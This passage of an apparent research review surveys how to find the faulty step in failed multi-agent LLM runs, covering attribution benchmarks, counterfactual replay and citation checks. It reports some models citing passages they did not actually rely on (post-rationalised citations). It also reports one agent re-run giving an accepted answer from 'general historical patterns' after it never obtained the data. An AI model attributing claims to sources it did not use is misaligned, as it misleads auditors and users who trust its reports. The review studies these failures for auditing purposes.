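Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) mainly examines whether a model's activations contain information about the faulty step. It first reports scores for several newer models that were simply prompted to identify the step.

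| Model | Right agent, short traces | Right step, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.08% | 52.38% | 67.86% | 35.71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.90% | 50.79% | 57.14% | 25.00% |
| Opus 5 | 66.67% | 50.79% | 82.14% | 35.71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.90% | 46.03% | 78.57% | 39.29% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.14% | 42.86% | 67.86% | 28.57% |
| Qwen 7B | 30.16% | 12.70% | 46.43% | 0.00% |

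The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29. A random guess would find the faulty step about 11% of the time in a 9-step trace and about 3% of the time in a 29-step trace. The true rates for guessing are probably somewhat higher, because lengths vary within each group and the faulty step is much easier to guess in the shorter traces. For example, two traces of 4 and 14 steps average 9, but a guess would be right 16% of the time. However, Chen and colleagues' counts suggest that these averages refer to calls to a model, and that some of the long traces run to almost 80 steps. The best scores are well above chance under any of these assumptions.

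A stricter baseline would always pick the most common position for the decisive error, whatever the trace contains. Chen and colleagues found that Magentic-One's decisive errors cluster near the start, so this baseline might beat random guessing by a wide margin. Zheng and colleagues don't report it.

They don't give the size of their test sets either, but the scores imply it. Every score on the short traces is a multiple of 1/63, and every score on the long ones is a multiple of 1/28, so the test sets appear to hold 63 and 28 traces. That is about half of the benchmark, presumably because the researchers needed the rest for training. The best scores correspond to 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28. Because the samples are so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 40% to 64% and 24% to 58%. GPT-5.6 Terra leads the next-best models by one short trace, and Opus 4.8 leads by one long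 trace, so the ranking among the top models means very little.

The agent responsible for a failure is easier to identify than the faulty step. Opus 5 identified the agent in 82.14% of the long traces but the step in only 35.71%. Knowing the agent is less informative, though, because one agent may write many of the messages in a long trace, and a reader still has to search them for the error.

More elaborate methods haven't clearly outperformed a good model with a simple prompt. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model divide each trace into subtasks, map which steps supplied information to which others, and work backwards from the failure. This method found the faulty step in 52.00% of the short traces and 29.31% of the long ones. The best models that read the trace directly had similar scores, though on a different selection of runs. Zhu and colleagues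 trained a small network on numerical representations of the steps. It beat the strongest method they compared it with by 4.76 points on short traces and 10.35 on long ones, and took 0.61 seconds per short trace. However, it outputs only a score for each step, with no explanation that an auditor could check.

### Experts disagree about the faulty step

All these scores depend on the assumption that each run has one faulty step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having three experts independently judge every step in 289 logs, which took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed for the failure, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one.

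Experts may disagree about how the agents should have approached the task. One may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first. Agents can also share responsibility for a failure. In a log that Wang and colleagues describe, the orchestrator recorded a five-minute walking limit at step 14, the web-searching agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. They consider it unclear whether the orchestrator should have passed the limit on more carefully or the web-searching agent should have paid attention to it.

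Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions. The experts could flag as many steps as they liked, so two of them could agree on the decisive error and still differ on minor ones. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one agent and one step, and they agreed more often. Krippendorff's alpha for their first labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they reached a consensus. The paper does not make clear how many traces were labelled by more than one annotator before those discussions.

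For the three-expert study, In and colleagues also had models rank the suspicious steps, and scored a ranking higher if the steps most experts had blamed were near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on runs from hand-designed systems, where a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter runs from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. The evidence only partly supports this, because a score of 0.44 is still far from the experts' ranking, and any reader will score higher on a measure that gives partial credit than on one that requires an exact match.

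In their results, combining one answer each from GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the two scores to 0.49 and 0.82, higher than combining three answers from any one of them. This suggests that an auditor can use the combined output as a shortlist of steps to examine, which is more realistic than expecting a single verdict.

### What a reader loses without the agents' inputs

Who&When's traces include what the agents wrote but not all of their input. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the source of at least 21% of its failures from these traces. They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that also includes each agent's full input. The runs come from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent uses a single agent to edit software, but its planning and tool-using components count as separate agents.

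In the main test, GPT-4o could read the outputs of all the steps and open any step to see its input. It was also given the right answer to the task or told which software tests had failed. It named the right agent in 65.9% of the runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the right answer or test results, these figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

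Chen and colleagues then removed information from the traces. "Metadata" here means details about the whole run, such as the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design.

| What GPT-4o could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The full trace improved step accuracy by 13 percentage points over outputs alone. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 76% gain, which is correct relative to the starting figure of 17%. (In one place they call it a 76% drop, but falling from 30% to 17% is a drop of 43%.)

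Inputs matter so much because the same output can have different origins. If an agent wrongly writes that there are 154 people on the trip, only its input shows whether it made the mistake or copied it.

Even with full traces, GPT-4o had trouble finding early mistakes. In the Magentic-One runs, it found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the trace, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors happen early, where GPT-4o found the smallest share. A bad plan can look reasonable until something that depends on it fails, and by then the trace contains many other suspicious steps.

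### What a debate system should store

Missing inputs should be less of a problem in a simple debate. If every agent reads the question and all the messages from the previous round, a program can reconstruct each input from the stored outputs and the prompt template. This stops working when the system summarises messages, changes their order or gives an agent private instructions, so storing the exact text of each input is safer.

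The following list adapts TraceElephant's fields to a debate.

| What to store | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, any documents supplied with it, and the right answer if someone knows it | A reader finds more faulty steps when it knows the right answer |
| Each agent's model and version, role, tools and full instructions | An agent's responsibility for a missed mistake depends on whether it had the job of checking |
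| The exact text each agent received before each message, including summaries and the labels on other agents' messages | It shows whether an error started with the agent or arrived in its input |
| Each raw message, with its agent, round and order | The order rules out some sources of an error |
| The answer that the software extracted from each message | The software may have misread a correct answer or failed to find it |
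| Each tool call, with its inputs, its result and whether it worked | A correct argument may rest on a failed search |
| The rule that ended the debate and chose the answer, with any votes or judge's decision | The right answer may have been present but not chosen |

Re-running a debate also requires the sampling settings and the program itself, but a reader can do without them.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, kept much of this for debates on questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. For every run, they logged the prompt, the correct answer, the final answer, and any actions by a moderator or supervisor. They also logged each agent's answer, confidence, reasoning and raw response in every round. Most of these records are outputs, so a reader would probably have to use the protocol description to reconstruct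 exactly what an agent had read.

### How much carries over to debates

In TraceElephant, roughly half of the failures come from agents that browse the web, edit code or perform other concrete operations. Their mistakes sometimes leave obvious signs, such as a script that crashes. A debate without tools has no crashes, which makes errors harder to find, but they can also be easier to find because the text often contains everything a reader needs to check an argument.

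Debate messages and trace steps are also different units. A small debate may have only nine messages, about as many as a short Who&When trace has steps. But each message may contain a long argument, so a reader that picks the right message still has to find the faulty line in it.

The definition of a decisive error also fits debates poorly, because several agents can make the same mistake in the same round. Suppose three agents work on the coach problem separately and all write that there are 154 people. If an auditor corrects one of them, the other two may still outvote it. No single correction would then make the run succeed, so it has no decisive error, even though a reader can see what went wrong.

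Such cases may well be common. Across six sets of questions, Pitre and colleagues found that 40.60% of debates began with a wrong majority and ended with a wrong answer, while 3.62% began with a correct majority and still ended with a wrong answer. The majority was therefore wrong from the start in about 92% of failed debates.

Pitre and colleagues emphasise what happens after an error. They had a language model label the errors in 3,211 failed debates and found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of them. This figure is less informative than it sounds, because a debate that contains a mistake and ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition.

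The comparison with successful debates is more useful to an auditor. Of 500 debates that ended in the right answer, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and the average was 2.4 errors per debate. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the successful debates and 35% of the failed ones. An auditor who finds a bad step therefore learns very little about whether the final answer is wrong.

The failed debates differed from the successful ones in how often the group kept to a wrong interpretation of the question (60% versus 8%). The true gap may be smaller, because the labelling model was prompted to explain a failure in the failed debates but wasn't given the outcome of the successful ones.

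The round in which a debate went wrong may be easier to locate than the exact step. Errors were most common in round 2, when the agents first read each other's answers. In a separate set of debates, Pitre and colleagues had a model try twice to find where premature consensus began, meaning agreement before the agents had examined the question properly. When the model found it both times, it named the same round 80.6% of the time. However, most of these debates had at most five rounds, and a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

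Sometimes the final error isn't any agent's fault. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) includes a manual review of 100 failed debates. In 65% of them, agents mainly reinforced each other's false assumptions. In another 17%, the right answer appeared during the debate, but the method for choosing the final answer missed it. If that method was a vote, the auditor has to blame the voting rule, which can't be identified by naming an agent and a step.

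### Finding errors in written proofs

Mathematical proofs are a useful comparison because each step is an argument that a reader can check, as in a debate. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read proofs written by language models and either name the first wrong step or declare the proof correct. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer for 72.29% of 350 olympiad-style proofs and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones.

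These scores are much higher than those on agent traces, but the tasks differ. Part of the score comes from recognising error-free proofs, and the first wrong step is easier to define than the decisive one. Still, the scores suggest that models can locate errors reasonably well when the steps are explicit and the text contains the information they need.

The same researchers raised the scores to 81.43% and 84.5% by adding formal checks. Their system splits a proof into small inferences, translates suspicious ones into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and ignores the result if the translation changed the meaning. The inferences have to be small because, if a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a powerful prover could derive c directly from a without detecting that b is false. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a debate's conclusion is right may overlook a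 bad argument for it.

A model can also miss an error when the false claim is unfamiliar to it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examined a small sample of 21 research-level proofs. A model that read each proof as a whole caught the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The other two made false mathematical claims that were unfamiliar to the model, in arguments that looked rigorous.

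The first error isn't always the important one in a proof either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark, Hard2Verify, that avoids choosing between errors by labelling every step in 200 proofs as right or wrong. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the proof, from recoverable ones, which need only a small repair. In the coach problem, the 98-seat error would be recoverable and the 154-person error fatal. This distinction comes close to identifying a decisive error without rerunning anything, though it relies on an expert's judgement of how much a repair would change.

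This task was hard for models. On a set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. The figure fell to 55.1% when Kong and colleagues also required its explanation and the location of the error to match the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete account of the error. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, so its approval was only weak evidence that a proof was sound.

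## Testing a suspected step by re-running the debate

A reader who blames the figure of 154 people in the coach problem is predicting that the school would probably have booked three coaches if the solver had written 144. Counterfactual replay tests that prediction by re-running the rest of the debate with the corrected figure. It can show that a message affected the outcome only if the auditor repeats the run enough times and compares the results with those of runs that keep the original figure.

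### How a replay works

In the coach problem, a solver writes three steps and a checker approves them. An auditor who suspects the second step would do the following:

1. Restore the run to the point just before that step, with the same models, prompts, settings and earlier text.
2. Insert "There are 144 people" in place of "There are 154 people".
3. Discard everything after it, and let the solver and the checker write the rest again.
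4. Repeat this several times and count the right answers.
5. Do the same with the original 154 left in, and compare the two counts.

The auditor has to discard the later steps because the error affects them. If the line about needing four coaches stayed in the text, the checker might approve it regardless of the total above it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurred alongside it. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, for example, reasoning errors were as common in the successful debates as in the failed ones. A replay compares runs that keep the original message with runs that change it, and both sets share everything before that message. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the change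 is responsible.

How to interpret the result depends on what the auditor changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change: repairing an error, inserting one, substituting neutral text of the same length, and keeping the words but attributing them to a different source. In one experiment they cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own thought. An auditor who corrects an agent's message and also pastes it in under a new label has therefore changed both its content and its apparent source.

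### Ruling out luck

Suppose the failed coach run would reach the right answer in 30% of re-runs even with 154 left in, because the checker sometimes recounts the pupils and teachers. An auditor corrects the figure, runs the rest once, and gets the right answer, three coaches. This is weak evidence that the correction helped, since a correction with no effect would give the same result 30% of the time. Allowing three tries and stopping at the first success weakens the evidence further, because a useless correction would then appear to work 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time.

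Suppose the auditor runs each version 20 times. Six of the runs with 154 left in reach the right answer, compared with 15 of the runs where it is corrected to 144. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 73. The correction almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. With only five runs of each version, a result of 2 correct answers against 4 could easily be due to chance.

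A figure of about 30% is realistic for some systems. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, collected 62 failed runs from agents handling refunds and product recalls for a simulated online shop. When they replayed these runs from a random step without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore score a proposed correction as

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

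with five runs of each, starting from the same step. Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models that proposed corrections. Its corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time and its causal repair was 51.3 points, so the original actions at the steps it chose must have succeeded only about 4.5% of the time. That is far below 27.7%, which shows why the comparison runs have to start from the same step as the corrected ones. A likely reason for the gap is that a replay from an early step gives the agent more chances to do something different.

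Lucky recoveries are rarer on harder tasks. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures by teams of agents working on the web. Restarting the whole task up to three times fixed 6.90% of them. Intervening once at a step that showed signs of trouble fixed 20.15%, while intervening once at a random step fixed 3.73%. The interventions at suspicious steps included tailored repair instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the right step.

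A run can also succeed by luck. Luan and colleagues re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 re-runs failed, even though they had set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness. This is a problem for the formal definition of a decisive error, which treats the outcome of a corrected run as either success or failure. In practice, a correction changes the probability of success, and the auditor has to decide how big a change makes the error decisive.

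A re-run can also reach the right answer without fixing the original error, and a count of right answers would still record it as a repair. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The original run failed because the agents never obtained the weather observations. A re-run gave the accepted answer of 30%, but its output stated that it had relied on general historical patterns.

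### DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. A language model first splits a failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, it names a suspect step and explains what went wrong. It then rewrites the plan, or the instruction that the orchestrator gave to another agent. The software restores the saved state at that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It repeats this three times for each edit.

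Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress. GAIA and AssistantBench are sets of research tasks for AI assistants, and GSMPlus contains school maths problems.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
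|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Many results were inconclusive because the agents couldn't do what the edit required. In one case, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could repair three tasks that had been inconclusive.

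The main weakness is that Ma and colleagues report no re-runs with the original message left in. If these tasks had a 30% chance of succeeding on a re-run, a useless edit would succeed in at least two of three runs 21.6% of the time. That is more than the share of diagnoses validated on either set of Who&When tasks. The true chance may be much lower, as Luan and colleagues' results suggest. Ma and colleagues also tried two other methods on the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When, in which a model criticised the final answer and then either revised it or let the agents continue for another round. Neither method corrected any of the tasks. This is some evidence that the successful re-runs were not just luck, but the two methods started from the end of the run, when fewer steps could change.

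The 49% on GSMPlus is the hardest figure to interpret. The agents had solved about 91% of the 2,400 problems on the first try, so some of the 214 failures were probably slips that a second try alone would have fixed. The model that wrote the edits was also given the right answer and told not to reveal it. An auditor who doesn't know the answer would find it harder to write a good correction.

### One failure, several repairs

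Ma and colleagues found that several edits can each fix the same failed run, though they don't report how often. In the coach problem, an auditor could correct the 154, or could leave it and have the checker count the people again. If both lead to three coaches, replay can't identify a single step as responsible. Choosing the earliest successful repair gives a single answer, but only among the corrections someone tried.

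This may explain some of the disagreement between experts that In and colleagues found. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 labelled runs from Who&When, they doubted the labels in 14. In 9 of those, the agents had made several attempts at the task, and more than one attempt contained a mistake that could count as the cause of the failure.

Canale and Soulis give an example in which an agent handled a customer's claim for late deliveries in 44 steps and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43. All five runs succeeded with seven of those rewrites, and four of five succeeded with the other two, compared with only one in five when the original email stayed. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, after which three of five runs succeeded, compared with none when the original step stayed. Another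 model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. All five of those runs failed, while three of five had succeeded with the original refund, so a wrong diagnosis may have made things worse.

Canale and Soulis distinguish an effective repair from a root cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy would be an effective repair, and so would correcting the payment. The skipped policy better explains why the agent failed, but an auditor couldn't tell that from the success rates alone.

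In other failures, such as when all three agents in a debate write that there are 154 people, correcting one message at a time may have no effect, even though correcting two agents together could change the outcome. A message that makes no difference alone may therefore still have contributed to the failure. Testing combinations takes many more runs, since nine messages form 36 pairs.

### Using replay to improve a diagnosis

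In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replay to produce training data for a model that reads traces, because replaying every failure would be too slow. They collected runs from six multi-agent systems. In failed runs, they corrected steps and replayed the rest of the run to find the decisive error. In successful runs, they inserted a fault and, if the run then failed, labelled that fault as the decisive error. They then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 2,000 labelled runs.

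On Who&When, the trained model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8–14.2%. Both comparison models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how the trained model would compare with current ones. The Who&When score measures agreement with human labels, some of which are doubtful, not whether a replay would confirm the model's diagnoses.

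Luan and colleagues re-ran successful runs without inserting a fault, and more than half of the re-runs failed. If *AgenTracer*'s runs were anywhere near as unstable, some of the failures attributed to its inserted faults would have happened anyway. Replaying the same runs without the faults would show how many. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report a related criticism from a later benchmark's developers, who argue that *AgenTracer* regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the fault can change as well.

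*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay as part of the diagnosis. A model selects a suspect step, and the system replays the run with a repair written for that diagnosis. If the outcome changes from failure to success, the model uses the contrast between the failed and repaired runs to revise its choice of step. On four benchmarks, *REFLECT* located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model as auditor, with the largest gains on traces of structured tool use.

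The repair is a message added to the conversation, so a helpful enough message might make the run succeed from almost any point. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues' controls include a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. The wrong-step control is especially useful to an auditor, because if a repair works equally well elsewhere, its success is little evidence about the suspected step.

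### Replaying debates

Most of these experiments use agents that browse, run code or issue refunds, but *Introspecter* (2026), an open-source platform, applies replay to debates. People can take part alongside language models and mark points in the trace where they think the debate went wrong. They can then change an agent's intermediate state and re-run the later messages to see whether the failure still spreads. The agents can either deliberate together or defend assigned positions, in which case they have to cite sources. The abstract presented at ICML 2026 describes these features but reports no results, so it offers no evidence that the platform helps people find errors more accurately.

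Agents without tools change nothing outside the conversation, which makes their debates easier to replay. To replay a group of agents solving maths problems, Ma and colleagues only had to save the conversation, each agent's configuration and the model settings. Adding this to an existing framework took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

The re-runs themselves cost more. Three agents that answer and then revise twice write nine messages. Changing a message in the first round means regenerating six later ones, and changing one in the second round means regenerating three. A change in the last round affects only the vote, which needs no re-run. Testing every message with 20 corrected runs therefore takes

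20 × (3 × 6 + 3 × 3) = 540 new messages

Messages from the same round can share their uncorrected runs, which add 20 × (6 + 3) = 180 messages. The total is 720 messages, 80 times as many as the original debate. An auditor can reduce this number by reading the trace first and replaying only the suspicious messages, as DoVer does. Not every replay will give a clear result. *Before the Fall* (2026) replayed 25 natural failures of tool-using agents and found 7 of them unstable.

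### The same model and the same state

A replay also requires the model that produced the original run. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but companies update or withdraw the models they serve online. If the company has changed the model, an auditor can still compare corrected and uncorrected runs, but the result describes the new model, which may not fail on the coach problem.

Even with the right model, the restored state may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include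 the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The final outcome was the same in every run, so an auditor who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing replay method that reports how closely its restored runs match the originals. Checking this requires comparing an unedited replay with the original run, not just comparing restored copies with one another. Replaying a debate that used search tools also depends on websites that may have changed. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

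### What the outcome leaves unexplained

If correcting 154 to 144 raises the number of right answers from 6 to 15 out of 20, the auditor has good evidence that the message affected the outcome of this debate. This is stronger evidence than a solver's statement that it relied on the total. Batra and colleagues' experiments with altered peer messages support similar claims about the effect on a single response, and a replay extends the test to the outcome of the whole debate.

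The auditor can't tell from the counts how the model used the number. The solver may have divided 144 by 48, or it may have remembered from its training text that three 48s make 144. The new line may also have made the checker recount the people, so that the correction came through the checker and not the solver's next step. The auditor can test for this by replaying the debate with the checker's message held fixed. But dividing and remembering could produce identical text in all 20 runs.

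## Checking the evidence that agents cite

The coach problem includes every fact an auditor needs to check the answer. Many other debates depend on outside facts, for which agents cite documents. A citation makes a claim easier to check, but a real document on the right subject may still not support the claim, and the agent may have made the claim for reasons unrelated to the document.

### One claim, four checks

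Suppose three agents are debating whether a town should put its new streetlights on more roads. A program has added five numbered passages to their prompts, and one agent writes that the new lights cut night-time accidents by 20%, citing passage 2. That passage comes from a council report and gives 50 night-time accidents in the year before the new lights and 40 in the year after. An auditor can ask:

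1. Does the source exist? The auditor finds the council's report and confirms that it contains these figures.
2. Does the passage support the claim? A fall from 50 to 40 is 20%, so the number is right. But the agent wrote that the lights "cut" accidents, and the passage only compares two years.
3. Did the agent rely on the passage? The auditor changes 40 to 45 and re-runs the agent, which should now write 10%. If it still writes 20%, the figure probably came from somewhere else, such as its training or another agent's message.
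4. Did the agent leave out contrary evidence? Another page of the report shows that daytime accidents fell from 100 to 80 over the same period. The lights are off during the day, so something else may well explain the fall.

A citation can pass any of these checks and fail the next. The first check is the easiest to automate. *SemanticCite* (2025) notes that comparing references with databases such as PubMed, as existing tools do, exposes invented references but not real ones that an author has misdescribed. The fourth is the hardest because the auditor has to look beyond the cited passage.

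Debate complicates the third check. If another agent has already repeated the 20% figure, the first agent could copy it from that message, so the auditor has to change it there too.

### How automatic checkers get support wrong

Researchers often automate the second check with an entailment checker, a model that estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The check is harder when a sentence contains several claims. The streetlight sentence, for example, contains a number and a cause. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) warns that a search may find evidence for only some parts of such a sentence.

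A claim can also fail because the writer cited too little. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 230 claims that did not follow from the premises cited for them. Many of these claims had incomplete citations, and the missing premises were elsewhere in the original problem. The streetlight agent's claim would fail this way if the two accident figures were in separate passages and the agent cited only one passage.

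Some checkers are especially bad at recognising insufficient evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested one on 1,025 claims for which the right verdict was "not enough evidence". It labelled 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted, partly because the software that combined its scores compared support with contradiction and gave too little weight to "neither". In one case, the software returned "support" even though 97% of the weighted probability was on "neither". The checker's accuracy was 74.3% on one set of scientific claims and 27.0% on a clinical set, where prompted language models scored 79–84%.

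Passages on the right subject may be the most misleading. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested a system that searches for evidence and then judges a claim. Among Wikipedia claims with too little evidence for a verdict, the system failed on 1 of 39 when its documents contained nothing on the subject, and on 15 of 26 when they contained evidence about a related claim. Agents in a debate usually cite passages on the right subject, so the second figure is probably more relevant to them.

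Short quotations help a person find the evidence but may not help an automated checker. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, in which an Advocate and a Skeptic argue over research claims and an Arbitrator decides the status of each. Every claim marked as supported needs a verbatim 120-character quotation from a paper's abstract. A separate checker gave these quotations an average support probability of only 0.338. Eze suggests that the claims summarise more than a short quotation can contain, but also notes that checkers can underrate valid scientific paraphrases. Human labels would be needed to tell whether inadequate quotations or checker errors are more common. The debate had a hallucination rate of 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for a single model criticising its own claims, a difference that could easily be chance.

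### Citations attached after the answer

Even a perfect support checker could not show whether the agent used the passage it cited. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means finding documents and adding them to a model's prompt before it answers. The paper calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the retrieved document also had a causal effect on the statement. This definition applies the idea of faithful reasoning to sources.

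Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. They call the second case post-rationalisation. A model that does this by superficial matching might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

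Under their definition, a citation can count as unfaithful even when the agent relied on the source. For example, if the streetlight agent misreads 30 as 40 and writes that accidents fell by 40%, the passage caused the claim but doesn't support it. An auditor should therefore record support and reliance separately.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. The model normally predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. The researchers took a short phrase, usually two to four tokens, from a cited statement and added it to the end of another document. They then ran the model again to see whether it would cite the altered document for the same statement. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" provides no evidence about which penguin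 is the largest, so they took a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, in one type of document, among runs where the model repeated the original statement. It measures how easily Command R+ can be led to cite a document for a matching phrase, not how often its ordinary citations point to documents it didn't use.

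### A controlled version of the test

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

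Their control measures how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the second rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. For random passages it was 0.2%. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the original answer cited them, so without the planted words the share that appears in the answer is 100%. With the planted words, 79–90% appear somewhere in the new answer, which without the control could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalisation.

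Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited before.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
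| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

They describe the original model's rate on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but the combined rate is 145 of 1,123, or closer to one in eight.

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. R-Search's rate on RAGTruth got worse, rising by 3.0 points, and no other change was statistically significant. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong citation loses no reward. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, whereas their training had let them search for their own.

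Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the moved citations. With the added words, the passage contained part of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. In the Joker case, the added words put Ledger's name at the end of a passage about the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

### Why 57% became 14%

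The two studies differ in too many ways for anyone to name a single cause. They used different models, search methods, and lengths of planted phrases. Wallat and colleagues counted only runs in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every run.

The difference in counting probably explains only part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan's four-word phrases reappeared in 60–74% of answers when nothing was planted. If they had kept only the runs in which the phrase reappeared, and those runs included all the moved citations, the original model's highest Wikipedia rate would have risen from 14.8% to about 25%.

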